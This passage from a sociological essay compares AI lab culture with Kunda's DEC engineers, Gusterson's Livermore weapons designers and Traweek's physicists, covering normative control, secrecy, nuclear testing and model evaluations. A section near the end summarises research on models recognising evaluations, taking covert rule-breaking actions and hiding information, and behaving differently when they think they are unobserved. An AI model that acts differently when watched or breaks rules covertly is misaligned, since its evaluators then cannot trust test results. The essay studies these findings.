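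This argument is persuasive about effort. If managers want working software by Monday, private disbelief does them no harm. But it defines resistance by the work that gets done, and someone who keeps a distance from official beliefs may also keep the ability to disagree when something important comes up. Kunda's engineers joked about a culture whose main demand was hard work. In an AI lab, the important disagreement might come in a review, when somebody has to say that a model is not ready. The habitual joker may speak up, or may be so used to treating official language as theater that a safety rule seems like theater too. I don't know how a theory of cynicism could settle this, so a fieldworker would have to watch what the jokers do when agreeing would be easier.

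The research on normative control also rests on less evidence than its confident tone suggests. *A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control* reviews 79 articles and finds that most of those from the first three decades were conceptual. Fieldwork and other qualitative research became more common than conceptual work only in the 2000s. The review divides the literature into optimists, critics, skeptics who doubt that managers can manipulate people so easily, and more recent critics who study companies that encourage employees to be different. Those companies have less need to suppress irony, because they can treat an employee's cynicism as part of the individuality they encourage.

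### What happened to the company

DEC sold about $14 billion worth of computers a year in the early 1990s and was the second-largest computer company in the United States. Its board forced Olsen out in 1992. His successor cut more than 60,000 jobs over the following years, and Compaq bought what remained of the company in 1998.

Schein says that DEC's values held firm even when it had 100,000 employees, and that their strength contributed to the company's failure. "Do the right thing" let engineers defy their managers, which suited a company inventing new machines. It suited DEC much less when computers became standard goods and somebody had to choose which projects to stop. Ross (2018), in *Leadership was crucial in the rise and fall of DEC*, complains that Schein looks almost exclusively at culture, and at his own understanding of it. The complaint is fair, since different leaders with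 the same culture might have made different decisions about products and markets. DEC's record at least shows that people's devotion to a plan does not indicate whether the plan is right.

If Tech was DEC, then Kunda and his supervisor, Schein, studied the same company and agreed on much of the mechanism, including the written values and the training. But Schein saw employees respond almost uniformly well and take the values with them to other companies, while Kunda saw management targeting employees' hearts and minds. Schein had been a consultant to DEC for 26 years, which gave him more time there than Kunda and also more reason to like it. His evidence about alumni is still important, because fear of the boss can't explain why former employees live by a company's values after it has closed. Kunda could reply that successful normative control would have the same effect.

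### Talks, essays and rituals at AI labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview that he spends a third or perhaps 40 percent of his time making sure the company's culture is good. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had 2,500 employees by June and that Amodei could no longer weigh in on every decision. Edwards described the same problem, and Amodei's emphasis on culture resembles Tech's response to it.

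Every two weeks Amodei speaks to the company for an hour, from a document of three or four pages, about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. A large fraction of the staff attends in person or by video. He also answers questions and posts his thoughts on Slack during the week. The talk is called a "Dario Vision Quest", a name Amodei at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. It has the outward features of a presentation ritual, with a speaker who embodies the company, a regular date and a prepared text. The name also fits Kunda's account of irony, because a slightly mocking title has become official, and employees who find the event a bit grandiose can express that by using it.

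The managers Kunda studied would have recognized part of Amodei's description of the talks. He says he avoids "corpo speak", the defensive language companies often need in public, and can be unfiltered with people he trusts. Staff who hear him speak this way probably learn something useful and also learn that they are insiders. It is harder to know whether employees are as candid with him, since his interview covers what he tells them and not what they feel able to tell him.

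Leaders at AI labs also write for the public. Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that OpenAI was, before anything else, a superintelligence research company. Amodei described the dangers he expects from powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Tech's internal publications reached people who already worked there, whereas applicants can read these essays before an interview and arrive already familiar with how people there see things. Outsiders can also hold the writers to what they wrote. But the essays are evidence of what leaders want people to think, and only fieldwork would show whether engineers quote them in arguments, skim them or treat them as marketing.

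OpenAI's leaders have used its stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, in much the same way. In a published letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". The letter explained a change in the company's legal structure, which staff might otherwise have seen in terms of ordinary business interests. Some earlier events were more theatrical. *Empire of AI* describes how Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy at a gathering of senior staff to represent an AI that had seemed to share human aims but proved deceitful. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that he had also led employees at a holiday party in chanting "Feel the AGI", and that staff had made the phrase into a Slack emoji. An emoji lets people take part while smiling at themselves for doing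 so. Sutskever has since left and the company has grown many times over, so these stories are weak evidence of what an ordinary week there is like now.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI after about a year, gave a calmer picture in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025). He wrote that people could start projects without asking permission and that leaders were constantly present on Slack. He helped build the coding agent Codex in seven weeks of late nights and weekends, and he recalled the exhausting work with evident pride. He thought the people he met were trying to do the right thing. An engineer at Tech could have said much of this, including the description of long hours that nobody seems to have ordered. French-Owen also warned that research, product and sales teams worked on quite different schedules, so there was no single experience of working at OpenAI. His essay is good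 evidence about one team during a successful launch. He left on good terms, and people who did not may have been less free or less inclined to publish.

### Control or shared conviction

None of these practices proves that AI labs shape what their employees believe. Many people who join a lab already think that advanced AI could be dangerous or wonderful, and some had argued about it for years before joining. A leader who talks to them about the mission may mostly be repeating what they already believe. An employer can profit from a belief it did not create. The sociologist Erin Cech describes a broader example, which *Control and Alternatives*, a text on labor and the tech industry, summarizes as the "passion principle": workers expect to find their jobs personally fulfilling, and they accept longer hours and worse conditions when they do.

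A lab can also exert normative control over people who were already convinced when they joined. *A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control* lists selective recruitment among the standard tools of such control, and Amodei says that Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. A lab might hire believers and then, through two years of talks and shared work, teach them which conclusions their belief requires.

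The best way to distinguish employees' own convictions from normative control is to watch what happens when a lab changes its position. Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The company cited competition and a lack of regulation, while critics implied that it was moving away from the safety-first identity on which it was founded. Employees whose convictions were their own should have reacted in different ways, some persuaded by the reasons and others angry or ready to leave. If nearly everyone had thought the pledge essential in January and unnecessary by March, and explained why in the same few phrases, that would suggest normative control but not prove it, because good arguments also change people's minds. A researcher would need to have asked employees before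 the change, since people don't remember abandoned opinions very accurately.

Following a group of new employees from their first week would help for the same reason. A researcher could ask them how much risk they would accept in a release, ask again a year later, and compare their answers with those of people who had turned down an offer from the same lab. The researcher could also find out whether junior engineers can cite the mission against a manager's plan, and what happens to them afterward. According to Schein, DEC employees could use "Do the right thing" against their bosses. A mission works much more like an instruction if only executives can say what it requires.

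Researchers should ask employees about their colleagues as well as themselves. At ConsultancyCo, 89 percent said they were fully committed, but 95 percent said their colleagues were. The gap is small and may mean nothing, but we would expect it if a few people had private doubts and assumed they were almost alone. Amodei counts it as an achievement that everyone at Anthropic "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". That faith may be justified, but it could also discourage doubters from speaking up, and their silence would strengthen everyone else's faith.

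Public statements can't show which of these possibilities is true, because a sincere believer and a well-trained employee would say the same things. A chief executive who praises the culture is also helping to maintain it, and staff who speak in public know that colleagues and future employers will read what they say. Their valuable shares in the company give them another reason to be careful. Private remarks are better evidence, but they also have to be interpreted carefully. Kunda's engineers show that a person can mock the company at lunch and praise it in a talk that afternoon, and be sincere both times.

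## Gusterson's weapons laboratory, its secrecy and its tests

Livermore could shape its employees in a way Tech could not, because federal law required them to keep secrets from outsiders, many colleagues and their own families. Gusterson wanted to know how this secrecy affected them, since most had not believed in nuclear weapons when they joined. He also asked what designers gained, besides data, from exploding their devices under the Nevada desert.

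### Who came to Livermore

The designers included more liberals than Gusterson had expected, and about 70 percent of those he talked to were active Christians, mostly in mainline churches. He also met Jews, Mormons and a couple of Buddhists. In the Guernica interview, he says a few evangelical designers troubled him because they saw their work as part of God's plan to end the world in fire. He reached his interviewees by referral, so these proportions may not hold for the whole staff.

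When Gusterson asked the weapons scientists why they had taken the job, they mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and lasers, and not having to wear a tie, but said little about politics. According to MIT News, many had wanted to avoid the grant proposals and tenure reviews of a university career. A professor whose students had gone to the weapons laboratories told Gusterson that those students were the kinder, gentler ones, and that the cutthroat ones became professors. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, thought most people had come because they needed work and the pay was good.

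If that is right, people usually came to believe in the mission after they took the job. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico disarmament organization, Gusterson says that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" and makes them serve deterrence. This is a stronger claim than Kunda made about Tech. Gusterson's evidence is mostly life histories, in which people in mid-career recalled, perhaps inaccurately, how they had felt at the start.

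### The clearance as an initiation

A "rite of passage" is a ceremony that moves someone from one social position to another. Arnold van Gennep, who introduced the term in 1909, divided such rites into a separation from ordinary life, a period in between, and an admission to the new group. Getting a Q clearance, which regular staff needed to see secret nuclear data, fits this pattern well. McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, describes the sequence at Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where she spent six years as an anthropologist. A newcomer received a basic badge, lived in a kind of exile among uncleared staff while federal investigators looked into his or her past, and finally entered the classified areas.

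After that, there were constant rules about small things. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* includes examples from Debra Rosenthal, who studied Los Alamos and its neighbor Sandia in the 1980s. It was an infraction to close a safe but leave the dial on the last number of the combination, or to have an office radio with a built-in tape recorder. At Sandia, people lost their jobs after a third infraction. One man there complained that he had to carry a bundle of papers under his arm when he went to the bathroom.

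Gusterson thought that secrecy set the scientists apart as a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, made them loyal to the group, and put them under a vague surveillance that they might start to practice on themselves. There is decent evidence for all of this. MIT Technology Review reports that the security checks supported people's pride in their skill and patriotism but also led them to avoid suspicious behavior, such as going to a peace group's meeting. Scientists could talk freely about their work only with one another. Their wives called themselves "science widows" in the weeks before a test, when their husbands were seldom home and could not say why.

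Isolation also made it hard to leave weapons work. Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and some academic scientists refused to send drafts of their papers to people doing secret work. Gusterson said that weapons scientists had "really mortgaged their careers to American national defense". A young designer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal that nobody reviewed his group's work and that "people can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows". He was unhappy and wanted to leave, so he may have exaggerated, but the secrecy rules that annoyed him also kept outside physicists from disproving his claim.

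Gusterson says that the laboratory applied the rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them in different ways. Some spoke out, including Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapon design program. In 1983 he told the Washington Post that the evidence neither proved nor disproved the Reagan administration's allegations of Soviet treaty violations, and the Secretary of Energy woke him with an angry phone call at 5:30 in the morning. He resigned from the position a few years later. Edward Teller and a colleague had given policy makers overly optimistic assessments of an X-ray laser, and Woodruff's managers did not want him to send those policy makers a correction. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, Brown (1989) tells both stories as evidence of Livermore's technical independence, but they also show that a senior man could suffer for exercising it.

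### How the work came to seem right

Most designers justified their work with the theory of deterrence. A hydrogen bomb exists to stop an enemy from attacking, so it succeeds if nobody uses it. By this reasoning, a nuclear warhead can be morally cleaner than napalm or a land mine, which burn and maim people. One man who had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school told Gusterson that he had chosen nuclear weapons over conventional ones for that reason. *At Peace With The Bomb*, written by someone who spent a career in the weapons establishment, says that most staff thought deterrence was enough justification.

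Brown, a Livermore scientist, gives a fuller version. He rejects "minimum deterrence", the idea that a few hundred warheads are enough, in favor of "dynamic deterrence", in which each side must keep adapting its arsenal to changes in the other's. On this view, weapons research helps keep the peace, stopping it would make the world less stable, and weapons buy time until politicians find a better solution. Brown also counts every year without a major war between the superpowers as further evidence that deterrence works. This inference is weak, because we might also see forty-three years of peace if deterrence was dangerous and everyone had been lucky. Dynamic deterrence also required weapons laboratories like Brown's to continue indefinitely.

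Brown says that the scientists constantly questioned and debated the ethics of their work with each other. But in one interview after another, a designer told Gusterson that he was lucky to have found somebody who thought about ethics, because the designer's colleagues did not. Gusterson concluded that many people were thinking about it privately and that the laboratory gave them no place to do so together.

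That is slightly too strong. Several Catholic scientists at Livermore had persuaded the Bishop of Oakland to start a series of meetings on nuclear ethics, and the seventh, held at the laboratory in December 1988, drew almost 100 people. But some of those attending came from universities and churches, and the laboratory had more than 8,000 employees. Most designers could easily have known nothing about their colleagues' doubts. As at ConsultancyCo, a person with doubts may have felt more alone than he was.

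The laboratory's language made it easy to avoid discussing what a bomb does to people. Designers called the bomb a "device" and said that people near an explosion were "carbonized" rather than burned to death. They also used many metaphors of birth, which some critics interpret as envy of women, though the scientists told Gusterson that anyone might talk that way about creative work. He reports that most of them mentioned the human effects of a bomb only in passing, and that they had come to see the body as "a set of components that undergo mechanical interactions with blast waves". Engineers need such language to calculate damage, but it becomes a problem when they have no other way to talk about injury and death.

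Gusterson compares three scientists who had seen bombs explode above ground. One found the sight impressive and interesting. Another called it stunning but had a heavy feeling that led to lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually stopped working on weapons. The contrast suggests that feeling physically vulnerable can break the habit of thinking about weapons abstractly, but three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

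The scientists' dark humor included jokes about themselves. After testing stopped, one man hung a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food", and another described maintaining old warheads as "polishing turds". Like the engineers at Tech, they could joke about their situation and keep working.

### Tents, contracts and conviction in AI labs

AI labs have begun to divide employees by what they are allowed to know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's tent before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also scanned fingerprints at some doors and kept some technology on computers without an internet connection. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up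 a trained model, including one that requires two people to authorize access.

Calvin French-Owen's essay about his year at OpenAI describes the secrecy he experienced there as an engineer. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and different Slack workspaces had different permissions. But information still leaked, and he regularly read news about the company in the press before anyone had announced it internally.

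The comparison with Livermore probably holds best for elite status and loyalty. Someone who joins a tent gains knowledge and standing, and has to learn whom to avoid talking to at lunch. A fieldworker could ask people whether joining felt like a promotion or a nuisance, and who had expected an invitation but not received one. It would be especially useful to know whether the people who test a model for dangers are in its tent from the beginning.

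Secret work made a Livermore designer less employable elsewhere, whereas an AI researcher who knows a lab's methods is more valuable to its rivals. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. AI labs enforce most of their secrecy through contracts and access controls, without Livermore's security clearances. People who can quickly move to a competitor may feel more loyal to friends across several labs than to any one employer.

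Livermore did allow one kind of openness that AI labs would find hard to match. In 1987 six members of Congress asked the laboratory's director to let Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and a critic of its policy on testing, study whether existing warheads would stay reliable. The director agreed, and the weapons program gave Kidder the information he requested. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts or policies to prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team may not have the same protection. Permission to report a danger is also much less than Kidder had, which was an official request, access to the evidence and a published reply.

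The ethical argument also has a partial counterpart. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Like the argument for deterrence, this one presents dangerous work as protective and depends on a claim about what rivals would do.

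But a warhead is meant to deter without being used, while AI labs sell what they make. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a new history by Benjamin Wilson of the Cold War "doctrine of development without deployment", under which university and think tank experts gained money and influence while advising the government and arguing for arms control. Matias found that warnings of catastrophe from 1968 read much like those of 2026. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from a warning, though a warning can be both profitable and true. Bomb designers could dismiss the harm a bomb would do by saying that nobody would ever use it. AI developers can't claim to follow the same doctrine, so their ethical argument has to cover the harm their products do in ordinary use.

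Leaders of AI labs publish essays on how badly things could go, a subject Livermore's designers mostly kept to themselves. That doesn't mean an employee can say over lunch that the lab should stop. Gusterson's question about what colleagues think would be worth repeating at AI labs, asked separately about the dangers of AI in general and about the person's own project.

### What happened at a nuclear test

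Designers competed to test their ideas, and review committees chose only a few proposals for the schedule. An elite designer then spent about eighteen months preparing for the test. Workers in Nevada dug a deep hole, lowered the device into it with a canister of instruments, and filled the hole to keep radiation from escaping. The instruments had a fraction of a microsecond or so to measure the explosion before it vaporized them. People in the control room saw needles flicker on the oscilloscopes. Within a few hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater. Gusterson says that by the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million and the United States carried out about eighteen a year.

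The test was an experiment that used instruments to check the designer's predicted yield. Gusterson also calls it a ritual because of its effect on the people involved. They had worked as a tightly bonded team, and many felt a letdown afterward. Overcoming many technical obstacles also strengthened their shared belief that competent people can control nuclear weapons. He told Dreifus that, at a deep level, this was how scientists convinced themselves that they controlled the weapons rather than the other way around.

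Gusterson goes further and describes a test as a "symbolic simulation" of "the system of deterrence itself". He means that the feeling of mastery in Nevada carried over to the political world, where leaders are supposed to keep thousands of warheads under control for decades. On this reading, the test gave designers a feeling of control over a risk they could otherwise do little about. Malinowski similarly observed that Trobriand fishermen used no magic in the safe lagoon and a great deal of it on the open sea. Gusterson's attractive idea rests on his interpretation of how people talked, and the designers might have trusted deterrence just as much without the tests.

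Gusterson's evidence is better on training and rank. Novices worked under experienced designers until they got tests of their own. McNamara found that newcomers at Los Alamos took on more responsibility and risk as they took part in more of the process, and that a complicated test might involve hundreds of people, from physicists and machinists to secretaries and crane operators. A senior designer she calls Robert asked, "Now who certifies the experts?" He pointed out that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had never needed anything similar because tests showed who was good.

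Calling a nuclear test a ritual does not show whether the bomb works. A device either produces the expected yield or fizzles, whatever the people in the control room feel about it, and it is unusual for a ritual to be able to fail so publicly. This would refute Gusterson's interpretation if he had offered the ritual as an alternative to the physics, but he did not.

The social side of testing is part of the technical case for trusting a warhead. Tests cost too much for anyone to repeat one design many times, so the laboratories never had a statistical estimate of how often a given warhead would work. According to McNamara, military planners trusted the designers' collective judgment because of their long record of building devices that exploded as intended. If confidence in an untested warhead depends on confidence in the people who vouch for it, then it matters how those people earned their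 reputations. A single explosion provides evidence about that device and some evidence about its designers, but none that deterrence will hold. Gusterson's account of ritual helps explain why designers may have felt that tests supported that belief too.

### How Livermore gave up testing

Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, since other sites manufactured the weapons. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended testing in 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, the laboratory replied that nobody could be sure of aging weapons without exploding some. Kidder disagreed, arguing in a report to Congress that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable by using their judgment and remanufacturing weapons as they wore out. The head of the weapons program produced an official study of the same question with Brown and another colleague. The laboratories won the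 argument in the late 1980s.

They lost it when the Cold War ended. Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, extended it. Von Hippel (2019) recounts in *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* that Congress approved a moratorium a year later and President George H. W. Bush signed it very reluctantly. Its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that also paid for a huge particle accelerator in Texas, a state Bush needed in that year's election. The last American test had taken place on September 23, 1992. One geophysicist at Los Alamos remembered people saying they should leave their houses and walk away because the place no longer had a mission.

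The law still allowed up to fifteen tests to prepare the stockpile for a permanent ban. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, feared that these would lead back to regular testing. On May 17 and 18, 1993, she brought the directors of the weapons laboratories and their advisers to Washington to make their case. They arrived with a full-size model of a nuclear weapon, cut in half, to teach her how one worked. To their dismay, she had also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favored a ban, Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel. Officials had rushed von Hippel's security clearance through in one day. O'Leary watched the two sides argue.

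Gusterson later interviewed ten people who were there, including O'Leary. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he says that their accounts differ but agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director proposed that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before. In an account published by PBS, von Hippel says that the resulting program was meant to maintain both the laboratories' competence and their funding. In August 1995, Clinton declared an end to all American tests, and he signed an international test ban treaty the following year.

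The program, called stockpile stewardship, began at about $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by 2015. It paid for supercomputers, X-ray machines that photograph a mock weapon as it implodes, and the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. Livermore had particular reason to welcome the program. In February 1995 an advisory panel had proposed moving the lab's weapons design work to Los Alamos, according to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*.

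The weapons laboratories now had to certify each type of warhead every year without exploding one. From about 2000 their experts worked on ways to state a weapon's margin against failure and their uncertainty about that margin. They also had to persuade the people who would use the weapons. In an oral history at the Nuclear Museum, one participant recalls a "Confidence Conference" hosted by the military's Strategic Command, which he calls the laboratories' principal customer. The three laboratory directors and their experts met there with leaders of the Energy Department and the armed services.

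Within about ten years, the laboratory went from insisting that tests were indispensable to certifying weapons without them, and it built a consensus among its staff for the new position. The timing supports the cynical view that money changed the laboratory's position, but the money also bought instruments and computers that did not exist when the laboratory made its original argument, and older designers still said that nothing could replace a live test. Kidder fits the cynical view least. He had argued that tests were unnecessary, yet he criticized stewardship because he had wanted exact copies of proven designs, while the program let weapons change gradually as scientists refurbished them.

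Gusterson remained uneasy about relying on computer codes. In 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure that his judgment is excellent. According to a 2012 government report, shots at the National Ignition Facility were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. The facility's former director had expected it to reach ignition, the point at which more energy comes out of the target than the laser puts in, by the end of that year, but it did not do so until December 2022.

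### Skill that nobody wrote down

The drunk driver remark is close to the argument of sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and so store and copy it. Tacit knowledge has not been formulated, and perhaps cannot be, so people learn it mainly from each other. If designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge that designers acquire through tests, a long enough test ban would let the skill die out, and a future generation could have all the documents and still not know which changes in an old warhead matter.

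McNamara watched people at Los Alamos struggle with this. She spent a couple of hours with a retiree who was annotating data from a 1980s test, because someone without test experience might not know what had distorted the data. "This is all in my head," he told her. The laboratories filmed veterans and scanned documents, but she doubted that this would preserve much knowledge, since a memo loses a good deal of its meaning once the work around it has ended. She had more hope for a two-year course in which senior designers taught novices, examined a thesis and told stories of brilliant solutions and embarrassing failures.

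McNamara, whose 2006 paper came out of Sandia, thought that MacKenzie and Spinardi had underestimated the weapons community. Almost fifteen years after the last test, nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal, and new designers were arriving who found the work exciting. This is good evidence that confidence survived but much weaker evidence that skill did, because without tests a loss of skill wouldn't show. McNamara is careful to write about how experts produce confidence, which is easy to confuse with whether they have kept their skill. Gusterson's colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study suggested to him that what matters may be whether people believe the weapons work. That may be true for deterring an enemy, but it would be a poor standard for an AI lab, where a false belief in a model's safety would not protect anyone.

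### Model evaluations as proof

AI labs run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Under their published rules, decisions often depend on the results. In one evaluation Anthropic reported in May 2025, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The company said it could not rule out the danger and applied stricter protections.

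This is stronger evidence than a nuclear test in one respect, because a lab can run many evaluations thousands of times on exact copies of a model and so get the statistics that weapons designers never had. It is weaker in another respect, because the volunteers' plans stand in for a weapon that nobody built, whereas a test in Nevada produced the explosion that people wanted to know about. Somebody therefore has to judge how much a good plan would help a real attacker. In this way an evaluation looks more like stockpile stewardship, in which experts put together many partial experiments and then vouch for the whole, than like a nuclear test.

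AI labs have the opposite incentive, though. Livermore wanted more tests because tests were its product, whereas an AI lab's product is the model, which an extra month of evaluation delays. An outsider had reason to suspect Livermore of exaggerating how much testing it needed, and has reason to suspect an AI lab of doing too little. When a lab announces that a new kind of evidence can replace an old one, a researcher should still remember Livermore's reversal and ask what happened to people who, like Kidder, disagreed.

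Running evaluations may also be a poor route to status in an AI lab. Training a very large model seems a more likely equivalent of the nuclear test, since it is expensive, takes months of preparation by people from many specialties, and is hard to repeat. In a video that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that the project began about two years earlier and involved hundreds of people. They told a story about a strange software bug that almost none of them had suspected, much as veterans at Los Alamos told novices about old tests. They also estimated that five to ten people could now retrain the earlier GPT-4. The skill needed to train such a model seems to have become explicit, or at least built into tools, far faster than one would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. A fieldworker might find that people who have worked on a big training run outrank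 those who evaluate its result, which would affect whose doubts are taken seriously.

Publishing evaluation results at a launch is partly a ceremony, rather like the Confidence Conference, in which experts assure an audience that they have looked at the dangers. The results can still be true, just as a nuclear test in Nevada could be a ritual and still set off a working bomb. To find out whether an evaluation is only a ceremony, a researcher could ask staff in advance which result would delay the release. If nobody can name one, the evaluation probably has little effect on the decision.

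The worry about young designers and their codes applies almost unchanged to AI labs. These labs increasingly use one model to question another and grade its answers, because people cannot read so many transcripts. Someone who has read hundreds of them will know how a grader goes wrong, while someone who has seen only the scores may be overconfident in them.

### When the model recognizes the test

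Unlike a warhead, an AI model might behave differently because it is being watched. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model would need this ability to change its behavior for a test, but having the ability doesn't mean that it does so.

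Later that year Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found signs that behavior does change. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. But after training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it indicated that they were being evaluated and more if it indicated that they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, though the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

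Anthropic met the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. During some tests, the model wrote that it thought it was being tested and would prefer the testers to be honest about it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Experts use such methods, like the stewardship program's X-ray machines, to look inside an object because they can't perform the direct test or can't fully trust it. In both cases, they also have to judge whether the instrument is measuring the right thing.

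These experiments leave out how testers respond when the model detects that it is being tested, which Gusterson's approach would examine. The testers might discard the transcript, count it as a pass, or spend another week making the situation more realistic. A team with a launch date and several hundred such transcripts has to choose, and newcomers learn from that choice what their colleagues accept as proof.

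## Traweek's physicists, their training and their machine time

Particle physicists compete for time on an accelerator, much as Livermore's designers competed for a place on the test schedule. An accelerator drives electrons or protons to nearly the speed of light and collides them with a target or with each other, while a detector records the debris. "Beamtime" means the hours when the accelerator sends its beam to a particular group's experiment. A detector that took years to build records nothing without it. There is never enough beamtime, so groups write proposals, a committee of physicists reviews them, and the lab's director decides which to schedule.

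Unlike the designers, Traweek's physicists disliked secret work. They saw it as applied research, the use of established ideas on less challenging problems, and were proud that SLAC did none. Traweek could therefore watch the competition for machine time from inside.

### What each stage of a career teaches

Traweek describes a physicist's career in stages, each with its own lessons. Undergraduates learn that their professors are giving them a shortened version of physics, which is all they can handle for now. They also learn that particle physics leads the other sciences, which encourages anyone hoping to enter it. Graduate students must master the material and follow instructions without adding their own interpretations. Their seniors value students who are "meticulous, patient, and persistent".

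These virtues are not enough for a postdoc, a researcher on a short contract after the doctorate. Postdocs have to learn from conversation with their peers instead of going straight to the literature, and they must sound confident enough to convince others that their work matters. Colleagues now accept what Traweek calls "social eccentricity and childlike egoism". Someone whose teachers have rewarded obedience for years has to notice, without being told, that the rules have changed.

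Physicists officially describe group work as cooperative, but Traweek found a "disguised message that only competition and transgression will prevail". Postdocs picked up this message partly from stories about how successful physicists had behaved. Most postdocs did not get a permanent job in the field, so misreading the message could end a career. Senior physicists, who had come through the same selection, thought it was fair and produced good physics.

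Novices also had to learn how much rule-breaking was safe. In her 2020 prize lecture, *I Prefer the Map*, Traweek recalls a physicist whose eccentricity showed newcomers how far they could go. He was disoriented when a Nobel Prize suddenly made him an insider.

Group leaders had to keep winning beamtime and attracting good postdocs, and one told Traweek that convincing others took great confidence and aggression. People at every level worried about losing time, because a rival might finish first or the field might move on. Traweek thought physicists carefully maintained this fear, as if nobody could do good physics without it.

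Science Musings (1992), a newspaper column, praised her account of these stages but called much of her evidence anecdotal. It ridiculed her claim that physicists imagine their relation to nature as sexual, which she supported with acronyms such as SPEAR and the shape of a detector's magnets. The ridicule seems fair, since an acronym is poor evidence of what anyone imagines. It also complained that she had left out the joy of understanding. That omission matters more, because people may put up with harsh competition for the sake of the work as well as out of fear.

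### How talk decides jobs and beamtime

Traweek found that physicists rarely read journals, because published work was old and nobody disputed it any longer. They scanned preprints, papers circulated before publication, mainly to see who was writing about what. For anything newer they relied on what she calls gossip. She compares a paper to the track a particle leaves in a bubble chamber, a trace of something that happened elsewhere.

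People's reputations traveled the same way. The Los Angeles Times describes an old-boy network for jobs and power, and quotes Traweek comparing the traffic in students and postdocs to marriages that tie families together. The physicists had a saying, "Knowledge trickles down and students percolate up." They were certain that the best people ended up in the best places. This belief is hard to disprove from inside, because groups with good reputations get the beamtime and students they need to produce good results, and other groups have little chance to show what they could have done.

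A new machine can disturb these ties. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found in its study of collaborations between institutions that building an accelerator reliably changed who worked with whom. For example, three of six collaborations that had run experiments at SLAC came together to plan new experiments for a later machine there.

Physicists still rely on gossip in the internet era, though papers now matter more than Traweek thought. *Beams of particles and papers* (Delfanti, 2016) draws on interviews with twenty particle physicists in Italy and California. Almost all of the field's papers now appear first on an open online archive, and theorists time their reading and writing to its daily list. Experimentalists work in collaborations of hundreds or thousands that list authors alphabetically, so no individual stands out, and they look for other ways to get their names noticed on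 the archive. One postdoc told Delfanti that news still spread faster than the papers, so the daily list held few surprises.

### The same physics at SLAC and KEK

In Traweek's view, a detector shows how the group that built it likes to work. One group at SLAC had a detector its members could regularly tinker with to rule out other explanations of what they saw. A group at KEK built its detector for stability, because its funders expected many years of use and the companies that supplied the parts were not set up for improvised changes. Physicists themselves joked about such differences. One joke was that nobody at Fermilab could "experimentally tie their shoes", while physicists at a rival laboratory checked the tension in their shoelaces by hand every half hour.

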